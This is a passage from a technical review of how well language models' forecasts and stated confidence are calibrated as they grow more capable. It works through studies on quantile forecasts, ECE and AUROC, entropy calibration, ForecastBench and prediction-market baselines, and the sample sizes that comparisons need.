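The published explanation doesn't quite fit these data. Merrill and colleagues write that capable models set a high 90th percentile that suits severe seasons, and so do worse in ordinary seasons, which are more common. But at 16 weeks, 79% of outcomes were above the stated 90th percentile, on average across the models. The forecast can only have been too high in the other 21% of cases. The worse performance must therefore come from a minority of forecasts that were far too high.

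The models' average scores support this reading. The three Mistral models, which are among the less capable, had an average CRPS of about 400 cases. For o4-mini, DeepSeek V3 and one version of Grok 4.1, it was more than 100,000. Such averages are a poor guide to a typical forecast. They also make the correlation sensitive to a few models. Without the three Mistral models, it weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer significant.

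Merrill and colleagues also expected influenza not to show the reversal, because its seasons grow less explosively. The correlation was +0.14 across 27 models for recent American seasons and +0.22 across seven models for severe ones between 1919 and 1951. Neither differs significantly from zero. Seven models are too few to show much, but the recent result makes a reversal as strong as that for measles unlikely.

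### Telling the model what the numbers are

A person who learns that a series shows COVID-19 cases knows that the curve will bend. Merrill and colleagues tested whether knowing this kind of context helps models. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" made no difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped somewhat with house prices. Naming the subject had stronger but uneven effects. With the country and start date in the prompt, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation also became positive for house prices. It became less negative for measles and the simulated epidemics and did not change for hyperinflation.

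Memorisation may explain some of the improvement. The models' training data surely included much about the COVID-19 waves of 2020 and the American housing crash, and more capable models memorise more. A model that identifies the country and date may reproduce what happened next from its training data rather than estimate the uncertainty better. The measles test avoids most of this problem because the added sentence said only that the series showed a communicable disease in a population. Among 23 models, adding that sentence moved the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

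Hyperinflation is the odd case, because the models did know the history. When asked what was happening in each country at the time, four models of varying capability identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues say that prompting experiments can't explain why models fail to use what they know.

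Longer reasoning did not remove the problem either. Among the 11 models that reasoned at length by default in the game, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56. This was stronger than for the full set but, with so few models, not quite statistically significant.

### Opposite verdicts on the same forecasts

Most tests of forecasting by language models use yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, and more capable models usually do better on them. They also did better on yes-or-no questions in the game, such as whether a treasury would exceed a certain amount, where the correlation with capability was +0.45.

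The difference does not come from how the question is asked. Merrill and colleagues used the five-quantile forecasts for the quantities that can collapse to derive the probability that each outcome would exceed a threshold, set at the median of the actual outcomes. The Brier score of these probabilities had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, while the CRPS of the same forecasts had a correlation of −0.51.

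Both can be true because the CRPS adds up a Brier penalty for every possible threshold. Suppose the Afghani treasury ends at 100 coins. A yes-or-no question about a single threshold, such as 500 coins, adds at most 1 to the growth forecaster's penalty, however wild the rest of the forecast is. The CRPS also counts the thresholds between 1,539 and 32,600. The growth forecaster gives at least a 10% chance of passing each of them, so each adds at least 0.01 to the penalty. There are more than 31,000 of these thresholds, so together they add at least 310 coins, which is more than the treasury held at the start. The forecaster who drew a straight line gives less than a 10% chance of passing each of them, and that chance may soon fall to zero as the thresholds rise.

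A more capable model can therefore predict better whether an outcome will pass any ordinary threshold and still get a worse CRPS, because of thresholds that almost no outcome comes near. Merrill and colleagues recommend using the CRPS or Brier scores at several thresholds in the upper tail. Their measles results suggest that the Brier scores could miss the failure, since more capable models did better at all nine thresholds they tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Detecting it would require thresholds well above nearly all actual outcomes.

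Which score matters depends on the decision. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its 200 beds is unaffected if the model's upper limit is a million instead of a thousand. But a health ministry that orders vaccine up to the 90th percentile could waste a lot of money if that limit is far too high.

### Newer models in the same game

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Merrill and colleagues, or to have repeated their test on models later than Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable one they tested. The closest work is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark built on the same game. It tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on 475 simulated worlds. The models again gave five quantiles for each of 11 quantities, between 60 and 300 turns ahead.

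The more capable models did better here. The correlation between a general capability index and forecasting skill was +0.84 when the models saw reports on every civilisation, +0.67 when they saw only what one civilisation knew, and +0.92 in worlds with different rules. The forecasts had long horizons, for which Merrill and colleagues would predict a negative correlation.

The scoring may account for much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues take logarithms of treasury and population before they compute the score, so a forecast of 32,600 coins for a treasury that ends at 100 is treated as wrong by a factor of 326 rather than by 32,500 coins. They also compare each model's loss with that of a simple trend extrapolation, and cap the result so that no world contributes less than −1. Both steps reduce the effect of the rare, enormous overshoots that seem to drive the earlier result. The score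 is still proper after the logarithm, but two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and all the models are imperfect on these tasks.

Li and colleagues also changed the game so that civilisations start at peace and can agree to ceasefires, which may have made collapses rarer. They gave the models reports from three points in time and a description of each civilisation's current plans. Part of the weaker models' disadvantage came from missing or unreadable answers, which the benchmark penalises heavily.

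Rescoring each set of forecasts with the other's method would show how much of the disagreement is due to the logarithms and the cap, but not whether the newer models are better calibrated. Li and colleagues do not report how many outcomes fell below each quantile, so the higher skill of the capable models could come entirely from more accurate estimates.

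## Does confidence in answers become better calibrated with scale?

When a question has one right answer, a model's uncertainty is expressed as the probability that its answer is correct, rather than as a range. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence each time and gets 700 right. The gap of 20 percentage points is equivalent to low coverage for intervals, where too few of them contain the true value. Because most models vary their confidence, researchers group answers by confidence, as Murphy did with forecasts, and measure the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight, is the *expected calibration error* (ECE).

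Like Murphy's reliability term, the ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of how well calibrated the confidence is.

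Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. These measures can differ for the same model, and much of the disagreement about whether calibration improves with scale comes from comparing studies that used different measures.

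### Token probabilities

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested base models, which have had no post-training, on multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence from token probabilities. It found that larger models were better calibrated, though earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that larger networks were more overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) attributes the difference to training habits. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new data starts to rise, whereas developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop when it starts to rise.

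More recent base models have little room to improve on this measure. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to recalibrate the next-token probabilities of 45 public base models and reduced the models' loss by less than 0.34%. But most people use post-trained models, often through an interface that shows only text, so they see only the confidence expressed in the answer.

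### Accuracy rises towards a fixed confidence

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested stated confidence in eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,271 school science questions from a test called ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and gave its confidence as a whole number. (In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option always came first, so Shen shuffled the options.)

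Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. ECE fell with size because accuracy rose towards this level, not because larger models expressed more doubt. The five Qwen2.5 models on ARC show how this works:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, if overconfident throughout | ECE after recalibration | AUROC |
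|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83% | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 88% | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 98% | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92% | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94% | 0.033 | 0.655 |

If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). Between the smallest model and the largest, accuracy rose by 58 points and average confidence by about 11.

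The same figures give something like a spread-error ratio. The smallest model's stated chance of being wrong averaged 17%, but it was wrong 66% of the time, a ratio of 0.25. For the largest model, the two figures were 6% and 8%, a ratio of 0.72. Calibration therefore improved, much as it did between Claude Haiku and Opus, but not steadily. The 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 1.5-billion one but also much more confident, and its ECE was slightly higher.

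A model whose confidence barely changes is well calibrated only on tests where its accuracy happens to match that confidence. On TruthfulQA, the 14-billion-parameter model was right 78.5% of the time and its ECE was 0.129, more than five times its ECE on ARC. When Shen retested three models with reworded prompts, their median confidence stayed at 90–95%, while their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. These results don't rule out that much larger models vary their confidence more.

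### Recalibration does not change the ranking

The column for ECE after recalibration shows that a user can remove most of the miscalibration with little effort. Shen used a standard method called Platt scaling, fitted on 200 questions with known answers. It converts each confidence c to its log odds, log(c/(1 − c)), multiplies them by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. This reduced the smallest model's ECE from 0.497 to 0.022, about the same as the largest model's ECE without any correction.

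The added constant is essential here because temperature scaling, a simpler method, only multiplies the log odds by a positive number. Log odds are positive for any confidence above 50% and stay positive after multiplication, so the method can never bring such a confidence below 50%. If a model's confidence is always above 50% and it is right 33.7% of the time, temperature scaling can't reduce its ECE below 0.163. The smallest Qwen model reached 0.168.

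Neither method improved the AUROC, and Shen proves that they can't. The AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher confidence, and a strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change that. Recalibration also doesn't help a user who accepts only answers at or above a confidence cutoff, because any cutoff on the new confidences accepts the same answers, with the same errors, as some cutoff on the original ones. For example, if recalibration turns confidences of 95%, 90% and 80% into 60%, 45% and 30%, a cutoff of 45% accepts the same two answers as a cutoff of 90% did before. Pohle makes the same point about relabelling forecasts.

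The larger model's confidence is therefore better only at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC of 0.655 is still modest. Shen looked for confidence cutoffs that would ensure, with 95% statistical certainty, that no more than 20% of accepted answers were wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one. On TruthfulQA, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could keep 44% of its answers, and 14% of those were wrong, compared with 21.5% of all its answers. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help identify its errors. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely better than chance.

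### How next-token training can calibrate meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues asked a model each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They wanted to know why a model trained only to predict the next token would be calibrated about the meaning of its answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. For each piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is a proper score. Suppose that on some kind of question a model gives 70% probability to its favourite answer, which is right only 60% of the time. If the model scaled down the probabilities of all phrasings of that answer equally until they added up to 60%, its average loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 per question, leaving aside the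 part that depends on wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss. They then assume that training makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

The adjustment is easier for some questions than for others. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it must change the probabilities from the first token onwards, before it has settled on a phrasing. It can do this only if it can already predict how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a mathematics problem solved in several written steps, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not written yet.

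The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, or after post-training that rewards preferred or correct answers, since such training no longer minimises the original loss. Only the link between calibration and the loss has a full proof. For the rest, Nakkiran and colleagues offer experiments and proofs of weaker claims.

More than 650 experiments tested models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, so larger models had almost no room to reduce calibration error. Calibration error also did not correlate with accuracy in these base models.

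As predicted, post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example answers was better calibrated than one trained further on preferences between answers. Base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics were also miscalibrated, as predicted, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples.

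Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond a mathematical limit. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and this limit falls as accuracy improves. This can greatly affect comparisons across model sizes. If all five Qwen models in Shen's study had claimed 100% confidence on every ARC question, their ECE would still have fallen from 0.663 to 0.082.

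### Eighty models on one test

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, made a broader comparison and reached a more favourable view of scale. They tested 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from numbers the models stated, and from hedging words such as "probably", which another language model converted into a score.

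Larger models generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC. The trend was clearest in the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the 8-billion model was already competitive with the largest. ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so the ECE trend does not show that the larger models judged their uncertainty better. The AUROC trend is better evidence, but it partly reversed when confidence was expressed in hedging words. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the scoring model treated these faulty responses as uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, which raised the small models' AUROC for a reason unrelated to their hedging.

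Among the strongest models, higher accuracy also did not always come with better calibration. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B were accurate but had poor uncertainty estimates. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode had some of the best estimates on all three measures, although its accuracy was 67%, about 15 points below GPT-4.1's.

On post-training, the two studies seem to contradict each other, probably because they used different measures. Tao and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models had better ECE and AUROC than the base versions on every measure. Stating a confidence or hedging appropriately requires a model to follow instructions, which base models do badly. Tao and colleagues' token measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 95% each, its confidence counts as 95%, even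 though the probability of that exact text is 0.6%. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is right. Post-training could improve results on these measures and still damage the agreement among samples that Nakkiran and colleagues studied.

### Long texts and disagreement between models

Good calibration on short answers does not carry over to long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, which is its average negative log probability per token on text it generates, with its log loss, which is the same average on text written by people. The entropy represents the model's uncertainty and the log loss represents its actual error. In a calibrated model the two are equal.

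In base models, the entropy was too high, and increasingly so as the text got longer. By this measure the models were underconfident, and their text drifted towards incoherence. Cao and colleagues fitted the relation between calibration error and model size for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. For encyclopedia articles and stories, the error was roughly proportional to size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large had only about 11% less error. For code, the power was about −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halved the error. On prose, newer model families improved somewhat faster with size, but still slowly.

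Cao and colleagues offer a simple model of why prose improves so slowly. They assume that a model goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, because more data keeps adding rare words. For the code they used, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. These predictions match the measured values well, though the comparison rests on three datasets.

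Instruction tuning reduced the entropy but increased the log loss. In the largest models, it lowered the entropy too far, turning underconfidence into overconfidence.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered disagreement between separately trained models of the same size as another possible measure of uncertainty. Some of a model's loss is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, is exactly the sum of two parts. The first part grows with the models' disagreement, and averaging their predictions removes it. The second remains because the models share the same errors.

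Disagreement between models and the error they share both shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly. In one family, where models of the same size differ only in their random starting point, the fitted trends imply that ten times as many parameters reduce disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing fraction of the total error, so if it is used as the stated uncertainty, calibration improves with scale. It still understates the error at every size, because errors that all the models share produce no disagreement. The size of the fraction also depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is.

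### Equal accuracy

If rising accuracy explains most of the improvement in ECE, most of it should disappear when accuracy is held equal. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) made this comparison in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 14B. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model's answer is right. On all the MMLU-Pro test questions, the Brier score of probes that read this activity after the answer improved with model size, from 0.42 to 0.39 to 0.27. They then kept only the 1,436 questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, so each model had an accuracy of 54.3%. On these questions, the Brier score got worse with size, and they concluded that larger models tend to be worse calibrated at equal accuracy.

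The comparison can't support that conclusion, partly because it has three models from three companies. The Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so the larger models' probes may simply have been worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Hager and colleagues also trained the probes on easy questions, which the models almost always answered correctly, so the probes had few errors to learn from.

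The selection of questions is a more serious problem. It removed many questions that Phi-4 got right and another model got wrong, which lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 68% to 54%. The selection also raised Llama's accuracy from 37% to 54%. If both models had been perfectly calibrated on the full test, Phi-4 would have looked overconfident on the selected questions and Llama underconfident. Matching questions by difficulty in some other way might avoid this.

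### A stronger model with worse calibration

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found a more direct counterexample. They had two models answer the same 300 questions by looking up articles over several steps, and at each step the model stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-32B, an older model with 32 billion parameters, answered 65.7% correctly. But Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps was 0.248, about twice Qwen's 0.125.

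Qwen was less well calibrated than its ECE suggests. Its stated probability was 17 points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. The ECE groups steps with similar stated probabilities, so some of these errors cancelled. When Lin and colleagues computed the ECE separately for each step that had enough data and averaged the results, Qwen's rose to 0.196, still lower than Gemini's. Gemini was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 steps.

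Some of Gemini's apparent overconfidence may come from the scoring. Lin and colleagues graded answers by comparing their wording with an answer key, and they note that this can mislabel some answers. Marking correct answers wrong makes a confident model look worse calibrated. Even without that problem, the comparison covers only one pair of models, from different companies, on one kind of question. It shows that a stronger model can be worse calibrated, but not how often this happens.

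The same study contains an example of the reverse. In a simulated household where tasks could take up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of its tasks and Llama 3.1 8B completed 32%. Llama was also much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.650 compared with Qwen's 0.209. Llama's AUROC was 0.293, so its stated probability of success tended to be higher in the runs that failed. Recalibration reduced its ECE to less than 0.001, but only by replacing its forecasts with a nearly constant 11%, the average success rate across all steps.

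## Do better yes-or-no forecasts come from calibration or resolution?

The best AI systems now forecast yes-or-no events about as accurately as the best people. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, where models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Their forecasts are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from them, but with lower p-values (0.14 to 0.16).

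The gap between the best models and the best human forecasters narrowed quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a one-year improvement of 0.015, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for Grok 4.20. The gap also narrowed on Metaculus, another platform. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

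None of these reports splits the scores into Murphy's terms, so the improvement could come from a lower reliability term (better calibration) or from higher resolution (better discrimination). Merrill and colleagues found that neither guarantees good forecasts of numbers. Some of the improvement also comes from the systems built around the models. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialised systems.

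### What the market price contributes

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters normally see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model that copies this price gets the market's calibration and resolution without adding any information of its own.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what this is worth from 423,396 resolved forecasts. ForecastBench publishes a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty, so higher is better. The right-hand column converts it back. These were the results for market questions on 11 August 2026:

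| Forecaster | Brier Index | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Anyone who resubmits the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Seeing the market price more than halved the test models' Brier score, but they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its objection is fair, but the superforecasters saw the prices too.

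Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores lower than the due-date price's by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that when a forecaster and the market answer the same questions, the uncertainty term cancels, and the forecaster's edge equals its gain in resolution plus its advantage in reliability. If market prices are already well calibrated, a forecaster can gain almost nothing from reliability, so Cassi's edge, if real, would be nearly all resolution.

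The comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters is less direct. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI entries answered up to 3,076 later questions, none of which the superforecasters answered. ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting the market's own Brier score on each question, but its index then adds back the market's average score across the whole pool. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave the superforecasters' market index as 80.3. By August the index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the newer questions in the pool were harder for the market.

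### Forecasts without prices

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, removed the market's help. They took 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six models the question alone, with no price and no search tool. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term, so a model's advantage over that forecaster is its resolution minus its reliability. These are the results for questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards:

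| Model | Questions | Brier score (95% interval) | Resolution minus reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 (0.173–0.193) | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 (0.181–0.203) | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 (0.176–0.196) | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 (0.178–0.201) | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502 | 0.210 (0.200–0.220) | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,502 | 0.234 (0.222–0.246) | −0.018 |

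The larger Qwen model was clearly better than the smaller one, by 0.024 (0.014 to 0.035). The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. About a third of that deficit comes from 34 questions on geopolitics, where Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.229, against 0.102 for Opus 4.1. The newer Sonnet was no better than the older one despite having an advantage, since about 40% of its questions resolved before its training data ended.

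Li and colleagues give separate Murphy terms for only one model, which they call "Opus" and whose scores match Opus 4.6 most closely:

| Questions resolved | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 (0.016–0.034) | 0.048 (0.040–0.061) | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 (0.007–0.021) | 0.034 (0.027–0.045) | 0.215 | 0.193 |

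On the later questions, perfect calibration would lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Any larger improvement would have to come from resolution. That reduction, the reliability term, is smaller than the 0.015 by which ForecastBench scores improved in a year, though those scores come from other questions and often from models that were given the price.

Resolution can't be negative, so Qwen 7B's reliability term must be at least 0.018, which is worse than Opus's. Better calibration therefore accounts for at least part of Opus's lead over Qwen 7B. The 32B model's reliability and resolution terms could take many pairs of values that differ by 0.006, so its lead over the 7B model could come from better calibration or better resolution.

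The two rows for Opus also show how the base rate can make Brier scores misleading. Opus had a better Brier score on the later questions even though its resolution fell by 0.014. Its calibration improved by 0.011, which did not quite make up for that loss, but uncertainty fell by 0.018 because the split between the two outcomes became less even, going from roughly 37:63 to 31:69. Both Qwen models also scored better on the later questions, and for them both sets of questions came after the end of training.

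### Recall of past events

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) reports Murphy terms for four newer models, but on a test of recall rather than forecasting. The questions concern events from 2023 and 2024, and the prompt included an instruction to use the outcome if the model remembered it.

The published terms do not add up. For Claude Opus 4.7, an uncertainty of 0.211 plus a reliability of 0.010 minus a resolution of 0.003 makes 0.218, but the stated Brier score is 0.102. The resolution column is probably wrong, because models that remember many of the answers should have high resolution. If the other figures are right, resolution must have the values in the fourth column:

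| Model (recall of past events) | Questions | Reliability | Resolution implied by the other terms | Published resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 993 | 0.008 | 0.139 | 0.002 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,150 | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 0.088 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,150 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.003 | 0.102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,150 | 0.024 | 0.094 | 0.005 | 0.141 |

On this reading, GPT-5.5 beats Sonnet 4.6 on both calibration and resolution, and about three quarters of its lead comes from resolution. That is plausible for a memory test, where a model that knows more answers can better separate true statements from false ones, but it is weak evidence about how well the models forecast future events. Bhaskara and colleagues also asked about 1,350 markets that were still open, but these had no outcomes yet, so the researchers could only measure how far each forecast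 was from the market price.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) varied more than threefold. Nel concludes that accuracy and calibration are largely separate. Nel also concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest ECE.

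Nel doesn't give Murphy terms, but one can calculate them from the published groups of forecasts. Brier scores computed from these terms match the stated scores to within 0.004.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Resolution of the yes-or-no answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.227 | 0.030 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.116 | 0.010 | 0.347 | 0.020 |
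| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.108 | 0.004 | 0.346 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.433 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.104 | 0.010 | 0.339 | 0.014 |

Claude appears to lead in both reliability and resolution, but mostly in reliability. Much of the other models' poor calibration, however, seems to come from misreading the prompt, which asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. It evidently stated its confidence in its own answer, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". Nel reports that GPT-5.2 was right only 34% of the time when it stated 90% or more, but that figure is the share of those events that happened. Another of Nel's tables shows that only 28% of its answers at that level were wrong.

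Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek each made the same apparent mistake on more than 100 questions, while Claude made it on few or none. The mistake also makes resolution look lower, because it mixes confident "no" answers with confident "yes" answers. In the last column, which groups the questions by the model's answer and ignores the stated probability, GPT-5.2's resolution is more than three times as high. Claude still leads, but with 300 questions, its lead over GPT-5.2 on this measure could be due to chance.

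Comparing average confidence with accuracy avoids most of the problem. GPT-5.2's confidence in its answers averaged 80%, 15 points above its accuracy. The gap was 16 points for Qwen, 12 for Kimi, 9 for DeepSeek and between 4 and 5 for Claude. All five were overconfident, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. The claim about reasoning is also weakened because Nel never ran GPT-5.2 with less reasoning. GPT-5.2 used more tokens than the other models, but it differed from them in other ways too.

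The sample is small for measuring calibration. The accuracy figures each have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the 5-point range may be noise. Calibration error is also biased upward in small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% events usually won't happen exactly 70% of the time. Such a forecaster, giving Claude's probabilities on 300 questions, would have an average ECE of about 0.06, half of Claude's.

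### Good discrimination with a poor Brier score

Newer models can have high resolution and still lose all the benefit to miscalibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. The 6,000 test hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs and genes, and experiments had already settled them, so this was not forecasting in the usual sense.

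GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Exactly half of the hypotheses were true, so the uncertainty term was 0.25, and a Brier score near 0.25 means that the reliability and resolution terms roughly cancelled out.

The models' probabilities were too low on average. Base rates may partly explain this, because Igoe and colleagues deliberately balanced true and false claims in the test, while a scientist would expect most claims that a given drug affects a given gene to be false. Prompting the models to start from 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Training an open model on proper scores improved both.

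### How many questions a comparison needs

*Foresight Arena* also contains a table of Murphy terms under the names of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and other models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated the forecasts behind it rather than collecting them from the models, and used the names as placeholders for a later test on live markets.

Their calculation of sample size is more useful. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities b and p for an event, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The difference between their penalties is

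(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

Only x is random, so if the event has probability q, the variance of the difference is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². For events with even odds and forecasts 15 points apart, the standard deviation is 0.15 per question. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 0.139/d² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d. That is about 350 questions for a difference of 0.02 in the Brier score and about 1,400 for 0.01.

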